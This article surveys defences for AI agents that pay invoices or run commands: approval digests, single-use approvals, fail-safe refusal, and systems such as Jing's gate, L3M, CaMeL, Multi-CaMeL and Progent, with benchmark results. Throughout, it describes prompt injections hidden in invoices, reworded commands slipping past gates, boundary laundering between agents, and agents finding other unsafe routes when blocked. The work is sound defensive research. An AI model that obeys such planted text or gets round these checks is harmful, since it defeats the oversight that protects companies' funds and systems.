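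*ActWithin* (2026) describes the Agent Payments Protocol, a specification for payments by AI agents, in which a payment mandate fixes the payee, the amount, the payment instrument and a checkout reference. When no user is present, the agent can sign the mandate itself, within constraints that the user approved earlier. The user has then approved a range of payments, so the protection depends on how narrow that range is.

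### What the digest has to cover

An approval protects only the details it covers. The European Banking Authority (EBA) notes that the dynamic-linking rule does not specify how to identify the payee, though an international account number is one possibility. Suppose the invoice pipeline instead identifies the payee by supplier number, and the executor looks up the account when it pays. Anyone who can edit the supplier file can then redirect the money without changing the approved request.

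Software projects often have this problem. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied 20 public code repositories in which one file starts an operation that also reads other files. For example, a reviewer might approve a short deployment file whose only important line tells a tool to build whatever another folder describes. That folder sets the access rights, so someone can add one after the review without changing the approved file's digest.

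Of 5,251 recorded changes (commits), 542 altered at least one file that the operation reads. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same. The uncertainty range is wide, from 36% to 71%, because a few repositories account for many of the commits. These were ordinary edits by developers, not attacks. Hossen selected repositories that split their operations across files in this way, so the share does not describe software projects in general. He also demonstrated the harm in a copy of one project's policy settings, where a one-line edit cut the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero without changing the approved file.

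One remedy is to approve a snapshot of the whole repository, but then any later edit, even an irrelevant one, voids the approval. Hossen's alternative covers exactly the files the operation is set up to read. Under that rule, about one commit in ten would require a new approval.

Choosing which files to list is harder than hashing them. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to produce approval records. They computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 runs, but they chose up to five different sets of files for the same task. Two records for a deployment left out every file that defined what it would build, and nothing in the records showed the omission. Hossen concludes that the checker should do the hashing and treat the agent's list of files only as a proposal. The checker can compare that list with the deployment tool's record of the files it reads. For a payment, the equivalent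 is to put the account number in the request or include the current version of the supplier's record in the digest.

Even a complete list of inputs leaves out side effects. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent permitted to mark an invoice as paid. A database trigger, a rule that runs automatically, also creates a notification whenever an invoice's status changes. The command succeeds but makes a change that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, compares the database changes with an approved list before making them permanent, and undoes them all if any is not on the list.

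In tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every clean execution through and stopped every incorrect change that the researchers introduced. The approved list has to come from the application or its owner, because an agent that wrote its own list would be approving its own actions. The method also needs a system that can hold changes back. Once a transfer has left the bank, for example, EffectMatch can only flag a mismatch and stop the steps that depend on it.

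### Using an approval once, and soon

Each approval needs a serial number that the executor marks as used, because a matching digest does not stop a second payment. If the executor receives the same $4,200 request and approval twice, the bytes match both times. One version of Jing's system did not check whether an approval had already been used, and it blocked only 77.8% of attempts to replay one. Once approvals were single-use, the system blocked all of them.

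The executor should mark the approval as used before it contacts the bank. If it did so afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave the approval looking unused even though the money had been sent, and a restart could pay the supplier again. Zhang and colleagues therefore have their system claim the approval before the first irreversible step, and the approval stays used after a crash. However, if the system crashes after claiming the approval but before making the transfer, the supplier goes unpaid until somebody issues a new approval.

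If the bank's reply is lost, the executor can't tell whether the payment went through. It should find out before retrying or starting any step that assumes the payment succeeded. According to *ActWithin*, the Agent Payments Protocol bars an agent from creating an overlapping mandate until the agent has a receipt showing an error.

Approvals also need to expire, because the facts behind them change. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky argues that a five-minute permission for one narrow action is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon. But a company might block a supplier one minute after approving its invoice, well within any practical time limit, so Zhang and colleagues also tie the approval to the current state of the task. When the supplier's status changes, the old approval stops working, even if the payment request is unchanged and the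 time limit hasn't passed.

### Refusing when something is missing

Any of these checks can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing policy file, a full ledger disk, or an approver who is away. If the executor treats a missing answer as permission, an attacker can defeat the gate by breaking it. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default requires the executor to refuse instead, so a payment goes ahead only if every part of the chain is present and agrees.

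The executor must also refuse to pay when the ledger is unavailable. Otherwise, an attacker can prevent the record of a payment by filling the disk. Jing's system refuses an action if no one answers the request for human approval within a fixed time. In L3M, Eisenach and colleagues treat a risky action as unsafe if the model that reviews it can't be reached or replies without a verdict. In an unattended session, a dispute that would normally go to a person ends in refusal.

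Designers who intend this behaviour can easily miss a case. Jing deliberately broke parts of his system in 32 ways, for example by corrupting the policy or making the ledger unwritable. The system refused to proceed in 28 of the 32 cases (87.5%).

### Jing's test of the whole chain

Jing's paper, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, provides the most detailed measurements of these mechanisms working together. The system has a planner, gate, executor and auditor, and consists of 1,635 lines of Python and a 17-rule policy. It governs an agent that runs commands and changes files on a Windows computer, so none of the tests involves a payment.

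Jing assumes the agent is the attacker, either because its goals are harmful or because a prompt injection has taken it over. The agent can write any command, disguise a harmful request as a harmless one, change a file after approval, and forge or reuse approvals. It cannot alter the gate, the policy or the ledger.

The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 normal tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
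- 122 attempts to get a forbidden command past the gate by rewording it
- 31 attacks on the approval itself, such as changing a file afterwards
- 32 deliberate breakdowns

Jing froze these cases before evaluating any version of the system. Five of the reworded commands could not run on Windows, so the main measure, effective attack success, uses the other 117. The main results cover six of the system's eight variants, leaving out an old control and an intermediate version.

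| Variant | Reworded attacks permitted | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Typed requests only | 22.2% (18 attacks) | not reported | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Full architecture with file-hash check | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| As above, with operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

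The file-hash check makes the executor compare the file it is about to run with the one the gate approved. The check raised the number of attacks on approvals that were blocked from 19 to 28 out of 31 (61.3% to 90.3%). It made no difference against reworded commands, which do not depend on changing a file.

In the original calculation, the final variant refused 11 of the 54 normal tasks. Jing reviewed them and found that five only read files, which the real sandbox would have allowed. The corrected figure is 6 of 54, or 11.1%, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 22%. All six refusals came from the sandbox. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not let the agent write to, so some tasks passed the gate and then failed. Aligning the two sets of rules might remove some of these refusals without weakening the gate.

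### Instructions in place of a gate

Jing also tested whether telling a model to be careful could replace a gate. He gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged 150 cases five times. By majority answer, Claude permitted 53 of the 59 reworded attacks, DeepSeek permitted 56 and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. Claude failed to carry out one of 30 normal tasks, and the other two models carried out all of them.

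These results look worse than the models' actual answers because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, to represent an agent that approves its own requests. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its decisions across all cases. An attentive person answering those requests might have stopped some of the attacks.

The models were also inconsistent. Even with the setting that should make answers most repeatable, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, whereas a deterministic gate gives the same answer to the same request under the same policy. The comparison is rough because the models saw only a sample of the cases that Jing used for the full system.

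### How much credit the role split deserves

Most of the fall from 98.3% to 7.7% has explanations other than separation of duties. Direct execution permitted 115 of the 117 reworded attacks. The simple text gate stopped 64 of those, and the rest of the architecture, including typed requests, the auditor and refusal by default, stopped another 15. The sandbox then stopped 27 of the remaining 36. Jing warns against crediting the architecture with what the sandbox achieved.

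Even the 15 do not isolate the effect of dividing the roles, because several features changed at once. Jing counts every request for human approval as granted, so the results do not show how many attacks a separate approver would have refused. No variant used a sandbox alone, so the figures also do not show how much the other parts add to one.

The controls stopped different attacks. A sandbox can prevent an agent from writing outside its folder, however it words the command, but it would not detect that a file inside the folder had changed since its approval. The file-hash check detects that change but cannot show whether the original file was safe. In a payment system, the nearest equivalent of the sandbox is a limit at the bank, such as an account that can pay only registered suppliers. That limit would still apply if the gate wrongly allowed a payment.

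Jing's sandbox figure comes partly from a model of how the sandbox should behave. He later ran 94 of the attack commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, 5 had an effect, or 7.6%, which is close to the predicted 7.7%. But the five commands that succeeded were not the five the model had predicted. One deleted a decoy file on a different drive, because the real sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's workspace only on the drive that held the workspace.

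A further comparison ran 88 commands with the protection on and off. With it off, 45 commands that had been refused went through, and none changed in the other direction. This supports the view that the sandbox matters a great deal, but the switch also turned off the approval requirement, so the comparison did not test the sandbox alone.

The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who designed both the system and the attacks and ran everything on one Windows 11 machine. It excludes collusion among agents, so it cannot show whether the roles would stay separate if an agent controlled more than one of them. The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to a payment pipeline, but the finding that an unbound or reusable approval can be exploited is more general, because Jing demonstrated both attacks on running software.

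### Faults that appeared only when the system ran

Running the benchmark exposed four defects that design reviews had missed. Two were the approval that did not cover the file and the approval that an agent could reuse. A third was a programming error that made two kinds of typed request fail every time. The software turned each failure into a refusal, so the system looked stricter when part of it was broken. Refusing by default is safer than allowing by default, but it can hide faults like this one.

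The fourth defect was in the ledger. With one process writing at a time, it recorded every step. When several wrote at once, some records disappeared without an error message:

| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing fixed this by making each process wait for exclusive access and confirm that its record had reached the disk. Losses fell to zero in tests with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Separately, the software skipped damaged lines when reading the ledger, so an auditor would not know that anything was missing unless another check counted those lines.

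A company that runs many invoice agents at once could easily meet the same conditions. Missing records would make the auditor's job harder, and they could weaken the single-use rule if the executor relied on the ledger to check whether an approval had already been used. Searches also have to stay fast as the ledger grows. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds until Jing made the search start from the newest entry, which cut the time to less than one millisecond.

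This kind of testing can damage a live system. In one run with the sandbox off, two attack commands reached Jing's live system through a network path and deleted a protected file. A monitoring check detected the change, and he restored the file.

### L3M keeps the writer from running the program

Approval is harder when an agent writes programs, because it can write an action that no predefined list of typed requests covers. Eisenach and colleagues address this in L3M by separating three jobs. A writer can edit a program but not run it. A gate approves the program's exact bytes by their hash. An executor runs only those bytes, cannot change them, and can write only to a new output folder. The idea comes from a memory protection under which no area of memory can be both writable and executable.

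The simplest case is a build script, a file of commands that turns source code into a working program. When a human approves an agent's script, L3M hashes it together with the files it explicitly includes and the other scripts it calls. It stores the hash where no agent session can write. Any edit to those files cancels the approval, and the agent cannot add instructions when the script runs. This closes much of the gap that Hossen found, though the hash might still omit a settings file that one of the scripts reads.

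For larger jobs, one agent can write and build a program, and another can run it. The parent agent gives the runner a digest of the finished program. A prompt injection that takes over the builder can produce a harmful program but cannot start it, and one that takes over the runner cannot alter the program. The builder still needs a sandbox, because building software can execute code. L3M enforces human approval of build scripts for every agent, but it leaves the split between builder and runner to whoever sets up the system.

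Jing attacked a working system and counted the attacks that got through. Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of individual checks, such as the rule that an approved build script takes no arguments from the model, but they did not measure how L3M performs under attack. They have no proof covering a whole session, and their guarantees depend on the operating system and other trusted software working as expected. If a human approves a harmful program, L3M will run it exactly as approved.

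They measured how much the restrictions lowered an agent's success rate on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer work. An agent in L3M with an unreviewed shell had a success rate of 41.7% when allowed three attempts per task. The rate fell to 27.0% when the agent had only tools whose effects the system could undo or whose reach a human had limited in advance. The same model reached 59.5% in Claude Code with every permission check off. Part of the gap between Claude Code and L3M exists because L3M's developers had not yet tuned it, but the drop from 41.7% to 27.0% occurred within L3M. A payment agent may lose less, because it needs only a few operations and its designer can define each of them in advance.

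## Keeping untrusted text away from the component that holds authority

A hidden line in an invoice can cause the maker to propose a fraudulent payment and the verifier to approve it, and the gate will then release the payment they agreed on. Designers can prevent much of this by having a component without payment authority read the invoice and a separate component, which never reads it, make the payment.

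### From two models to CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two language models. He wanted an assistant that could act on his private data, but anyone could email it instructions. In his design, a privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model can have the software display or send an answer by name, but it never sees the content.

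In the invoice pipeline, this keeps the hidden line away from the model that can make payments. But the payment still needs an account number. If the quarantined model takes that number from the invoice, the hidden line can make it return the attacker's number instead, and the privileged model will pay the attacker even though it never read the hidden line.

The 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* pointed out this weakness and introduced a system called CaMeL to fix it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) said the flaw was new to him and welcomed the fix.

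### CaMeL on one invoice

Suppose an employee types, "Pay the tool supplier's October invoice if it matches our order." CaMeL's privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
invoice = read_invoice("tool supplier", "October")
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the total due", invoice)
order   = get_order("tool supplier", "October")
account = get_account_on_file("tool supplier")
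if amount == order.total:
    pay(account, amount)
```

The privileged model writes this program from the employee's request and a description of the available tools. It has not received the invoice, so the hidden line in it cannot add a second payment to the program.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. The interpreter fetches the invoice and passes its text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format, here a number. The hidden line can make that model return the wrong number, but the model has no tools to contact the bank.

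The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The labels follow the data, so the amount that the quarantined model derived from the invoice carries the invoice's label, and the account carries the label of the company's supplier file. Security engineers call this information-flow control.

Before the payment runs, the interpreter checks the payment details and their labels against the company's policy, which might require every account number to come from the supplier file. If the privileged model had written a program that took the account number from the invoice, the dual-model pattern would have let the payment through, but CaMeL would detect from the label that the number came from the invoice and either refuse the payment or ask an employee.

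### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the core of CaMeL's claim as control-flow integrity, which means that the system can only follow a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan runs but cannot add a branch. A forged invoice can therefore affect whether the program above pays, by matching or not matching the order, but can't make the program email the supplier list to a stranger. The other part of the claim is that the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call, and how much this helps depends on the policy.

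Neither part ensures that the invoice is accurate. Suppose the supplier is owed $4,200 and a forger sends an invoice for $4,700. The quarantined model correctly extracts the amount, and the label correctly records that it came from the invoice. A policy that checks only the account allows the payment, and the company overpays by $500. Comparing the amount with the purchase order would catch this, but some bills have no purchase order. For metered electricity, the invoice may be the company's only record of what it owes.

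*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's control flow, which give it a different task, from attacks on its data flow, which keep the task but replace the data it uses. CaMeL's fixed plan deals with control-flow attacks, but it needs labels and policies to deal with data-flow attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measures how much these help, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant text in the material they read. False data succeeded in 49.1% of attempts against an undefended agent and in 25.0% against CaMeL without policies. CaMeL failed partly because the attack tricked its quarantined model into extracting the wrong values. Adding policies reduced the rate only to 23.1%. In CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence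 between values, the rate fell to zero. The paper cautions that complete policies are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a benchmark.

Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a criticism by Garby, Gordon and Sands, who found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets "hold payment" to yes and changes it to no if the invoice mentions a discount. If the invoice mentions none, the value stays at yes and may keep its trusted label, although the invoice determined the outcome. Garby and colleagues also found that information can leak when CaMeL retries a failed program, because the pattern of failures depends on the data.

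Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original developers, accept the first point and say their own extension of CaMeL inherits the fault. The second point does not affect their version because it does not retry. They also concede that Garby and colleagues' standard is stricter than theirs in one respect. That standard requires that changing the untrusted input not change what the system visibly does, apart from whether it finishes. An invoice pipeline cannot meet it, because whether the pipeline pays has to depend on the invoice.

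### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when several such agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarised, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted text in the database with an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

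The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source, provided the agents can pass results to each other in the ordinary way.

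An invoice pipeline would have the same weakness if a reading agent sent a payment agent the message "Pay this:" followed by text from the invoice. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by splitting each message into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's privileged model can read the instruction but not the data, which is sent separately as named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

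They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with the original benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. They set no policies, so the results reflect the fixed plans alone. Each attack success rate comes from 949 attempts:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
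| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, all the attacks that still worked were boundary laundering. The zero for GPT-5.5 without any defence reflects the benchmark more than the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large public competition, attackers who adapted to their targets succeeded against every leading model tested.

### Progent checks the action instead of hiding the text

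*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the agent read everything but restricts what it can do afterwards. A language model turns the user's request into rules about tools and their arguments. For the tool supplier's invoice, the rules might allow the agent to read invoices and to pay that one supplier. If the hidden line then leads the agent to request a payment to someone else, ordinary code finds no rule that allows it and blocks the call. The agent receives an error message and can carry on with the real task. Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL because it sits between the agent and its tools.

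Some tasks need new permissions partway through. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools the agent needs until it has read the email. Progent therefore lets a model propose new rules as information arrives, and that model may have read hostile text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises this step because a malicious tool result could loosen the rules.

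The current version of Progent guards against this by using a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare the new rules with the old ones. Progent applies the new rules automatically unless they allow any call the old ones didn't, in which case someone has to approve them. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. They do not state which release of AgentDojo they used. They left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent does not try to stop attacks that use only permitted actions. Similarly, it would not stop an inflated payment to the right supplier unless a rule limited the amount.

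In the test that produced the 1.0% figure, the researchers approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user, so the figure doesn't measure the safeguard either. It mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When the rules stayed fixed from the start, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a careful person reviewed the initial rules and each added permission.

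*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and Progent against attacks that adapt to the defence, using three of AgentDojo's four settings. With GPT-4o-mini, 52.4% of these attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 7.7% against Progent. The Progent figure is well above Shi and colleagues' 1.0%, but the model and the attacks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. Some of the *AutoDojo* team had helped to develop three of the ten defences tested, but not CaMeL or Progent.

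### What each design gives up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set out six ways to build such agents. Several of them also worked on CaMeL. Their common rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Each pattern achieves this by making the agent less flexible:

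| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot respond to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | The agent cannot add steps, and hostile text can still alter what goes into the calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Most of each document's detail is lost, and a document can still misrepresent itself |
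| Dual model | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model acts on values it cannot see | The acting model cannot judge the values it handles |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a whole program in advance | The program has to anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's wording before the model writes its reply | The reply cannot draw on that wording |

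The last pattern is meant to protect against a hostile user, such as a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a discount. The others are designed for honest requests, so they offer less protection if an employee pastes an attacker's text into a request.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be included in the email, but it can't make the agent send other files to the attacker.

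Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how planning in advance affects task success on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent learned something midway that called for a step its program did not contain. In others, an agent could not find the data it needed and returned something similar, and the program continued. An invoice pipeline that failed this way could pay September's bill because October's was missing.

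Restricting actions can have drawbacks too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers warn that this finding rests on a single study.

How much a company loses depends on how much its users' requests leave open. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, requests that name an action but leave details such as the amount to a document, and requests that leave the action open. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the action was open, and in 43% to 64% when it was not. Requests that leave the action open are also the hardest to plan in advance. Paying an invoice is in the middle group because the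 steps are known and only the details vary. A company could therefore have a programmer write the payment program once, and use a language model only to extract the details.

### What a verifier should receive

A verifier that reads the invoice is exposed to the same hidden line as the maker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a second model makes attacks harder, because the attacker has to deceive two models instead of one, but they say such defences cannot be guaranteed to stop every attack. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure in security, since attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Ma and colleagues' results support him. PIGuard, a model trained to detect injections, stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of adaptive attacks.

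Taking away the verifier's tools, as L3M does with its reviewing model, only prevents the verifier from making a payment itself. An attacker can still succeed by getting it to give a wrong approval.

The verifier should receive the proposed payment as fixed fields, with the label showing where each value came from. It should also receive the employee's original request, the company's rules, and records that the invoice cannot alter, such as the purchase order and the supplier file. It should not receive the invoice's text or the maker's explanation, because the explanation may repeat the hidden line in the maker's own words.

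Progent takes this approach in one of its steps. Before proposing new rules, a model decides whether the latest tool call could justify any. It receives the user's request, the available tools and the call, but not the result, so hostile text in the result cannot affect that decision. The next step lacks this protection because the model that writes the new rules does read the result.

Sometimes the verifier needs to know what the invoice contains, for example to check that the maker copied the amount correctly. A quarantined model can extract the amount again, and ordinary code can compare the two figures. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor with a similar split, in which one role reads the untrusted content and another gives the verdict, but the paper does not evaluate this monitor. The split fails if the reader passes on a free-text summary, because the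 summary can carry the attack.

A verifier that never sees the document will miss some signs of fraud, such as a misspelled company name or an unfamiliar layout. The company could have a separate model look for these, as long as its answer can only stop a payment or refer it to a person for review. An attacker who fooled that model could hide a warning sign or delay a genuine payment, but could not get a payment past the other checks.

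## What a verifier checks and what evidence it relies on

A verifier can base a "pass" on a fixed rule, a test, a mathematical proof or a model's opinion. Each pass establishes something different, depending partly on the method and partly on where the evidence comes from.

### One invoice under six kinds of check

Suppose the company orders 60 drills from the tool supplier at $70 each. The supplier delivers 50 but invoices $4,200 for all 60. The maker assumes everything arrived and proposes to pay in full, with the note "matched to order, goods received". The correct payment is $3,500.

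| Verifier | Input | Procedure | What a pass establishes | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The payment's fields and the company's lists and limits | Code compares them | These fields satisfy these rules | The rules and the lists |
| Reconciliation | The payment and a record from another source | Code compares the two | The two records agree | The other record and its independence from the maker |
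| Test run | The payment software and sample cases with expected results | A computer runs each case | The software gave the expected results on those cases | The expected results, and that the samples resemble real use |
| Formal proof | A precise statement about the software, and a proof of it | A small program checks every step | The statement follows from its assumptions in every case it covers | The checking program, the assumptions and the wording of the statement |
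| LLM judge | A transcript of the maker's work | A model reads it and gives a verdict | The model found the account acceptable | The model and the transcript |
| Evidence-gathering agent | The payment, the requirements and read access to company systems | A model chooses checks and runs them | The checks it ran found no violation | The choice of checks and the systems it consulted |

A rule that compares the $4,200 payment with the purchase order approves it, because the company did order 60 drills. Reconciling the payment with the warehouse's count blocks it, because the warehouse counted fewer than 60. An LLM judge that reads only the transcript finds "goods received" and no evidence of a problem. An evidence-gathering agent can find the shortfall, but only if it looks up the warehouse count.

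The test and the proof check the payment software rather than this particular payment. A test might submit one invoice twice and confirm that the software pays it once. A proof can show the same for every invoice and every order of events. But software that never pays twice can still pay $4,200 for $3,500 worth of drills. Comparing the two amounts would catch that error, which the proof doesn't cover. Proof is more useful for the gate and the executor, which run the same code for every payment.

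### Why the maker's account is not enough

Take 100 payments that the maker describes in exactly the same words. In 95 cases the goods arrived, and in 5 the maker was mistaken. A verifier that reads only the description receives the same input 100 times. If it approves each payment with probability *p*, its expected error rates are:

- false acceptance rate = *p*
- false rejection rate = 1 − *p*

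The two add up to 100% whatever *p* is. A more intelligent verifier can't improve on this, because its input contains nothing that distinguishes the 5 from the 95.

A verifier that sees only the maker's account can still catch a sum that doesn't add up or a step that contradicts an earlier one. It can do better with a log of tool calls recorded by the software than with the maker's own summary. But it can't catch an error that leaves no trace in the account.

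A second record helps only if it comes from a separate source. If the warehouse's form copies its quantities from the invoice, or the maker can edit the delivery note, the two documents will match regardless of how many drills arrived. A digest of the delivery note doesn't help either, because the note may have been false from the start.

### The Dixon embezzlement

Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, stole $53.7 million from the small city between 1990 and 2012. According to the US Justice Department, in December 1990 she opened a bank account that appeared to belong to the city but that only she controlled. She moved city money into one of the city's real funds, wrote cheques from that fund payable to "Treasurer", and deposited them in the secret account. She created false invoices from the State of Illinois to satisfy the city's auditors.

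An auditor who compared a cheque with its invoice would have found that they matched, because Crundwell had produced both. The auditor could have checked independently by asking the state whether it had sent the invoice.

The scheme came to light in 2011, while Crundwell was on leave. The city clerk, who was standing in for her, asked the bank for all the city's statements and received one for an account she didn't recognise. She told the mayor, who contacted the FBI. Crundwell pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in 2013 a judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison.

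The clerk's request worked because it covered every account. If she had asked only for the accounts listed in the city's books, the bank would have sent accurate statements and she would have learned nothing. Evidence from an outside party can still mislead if the person under review chooses which part the reviewer sees.

The same applies to an invoice pipeline. An auditor who starts from the company's ledger and looks up each entry at the bank will find recorded payments that never happened. To find payments that nobody recorded, she has to start from the bank's full list of transfers and match each one to an approval.

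### An agent that collects evidence and a program that decides

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a verifier that does its own checking. It receives the task, the record of the maker's tool calls, the final answer and the files the maker left behind. Six language-model roles then prepare the evidence. Applied to the drills, the procedure would run like this:

1. An extractor breaks the maker's account into separate claims, such as "the order was for 60 drills" and "60 drills arrived", and notes which claims depend on which.
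2. A compiler lists the conditions that each claim has to meet. A critic attacks the list by looking for a situation that meets every condition but is still wrong, or one that is right but fails a condition.
3. For each condition, one role proposes a check, another runs it, and another reviews whether the check was adequate and ran as described.
4. A fixed program works out the verdict and saves the claims, checks and results as a certificate that other people can inspect and rerun.

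For the final claim, that the payment is correct, the compiler receives only the task and basic information about the files as they were before the maker started. It doesn't get the maker's account, so the maker can't replace "pay for what arrived" with the easier goal "match the order".

The fixed program assigns the result by set rules, and no model can award a pass directly. One conclusive violation of a required condition makes the result "refuted". If every condition holds, the result is "verified" when all the evidence is conclusive and "supported" when some of it is weaker. If some conditions hold and the rest cannot be checked, the result is "partial". A crash or a failed review makes it "unverified".

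The program also distinguishes between evidence from the record and evidence from the world. The maker's logged query to the warehouse system would be record evidence, while a new query by the verifier would be world evidence. If the final claim relies only on record evidence, the program marks it "unverified".

All this ensures that the verdict follows from the saved results, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still have listed the wrong conditions or chosen unsuitable checks. The separation between roles was also weaker in their experiments than in the design. A sandbox isolated the roles that handled evidence, but only instructions in each role's prompt limited which tools it could use.

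### How it compares with scoring a transcript

Sun and colleagues compared their system with LLM-as-a-Verifier, an earlier method in which a model reads transcripts and scores them. They used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, with five recorded attempts at each, and asked each verifier to pick the best attempt. In 53 tasks the choice made no difference, because all five attempts had passed or all five had failed. The other 36 are the real test:

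| Verifier | Success on the 36 tasks | Success on all 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript scoring, same model | 24 | 74 |
| Transcript scoring, best reported version | about 28 | about 78 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 30 | 80 |
| Best possible | 36 | 86 |

The transcript scores were hard to use because they were close together. Of the 180 scores for these 36 tasks, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, so tiny differences decided which attempt won.

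The new system leads the best reported scoring method by only about two tasks, and that method used a different model. The counting rule may also have helped the new system. A task counted as a success if a passing attempt was among the top-ranked ones, which favours a verifier that produces more ties because it has few verdict levels.

In another experiment, the verifier ran alongside a working agent and sent it counterexamples. With the verifier, the agent solved 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems, up from 8, 73 of 87 terminal tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. Each result comes from a single run per task. The agent solved 16 of the terminal tasks only with the verifier and 6 only without it. Work took about ten times as long with the verifier, and on two of the three benchmarks the system sent the agent back if it tried to stop without a certificate. Some of the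 improvement may come from this extra work rather than from the quality of the checks.

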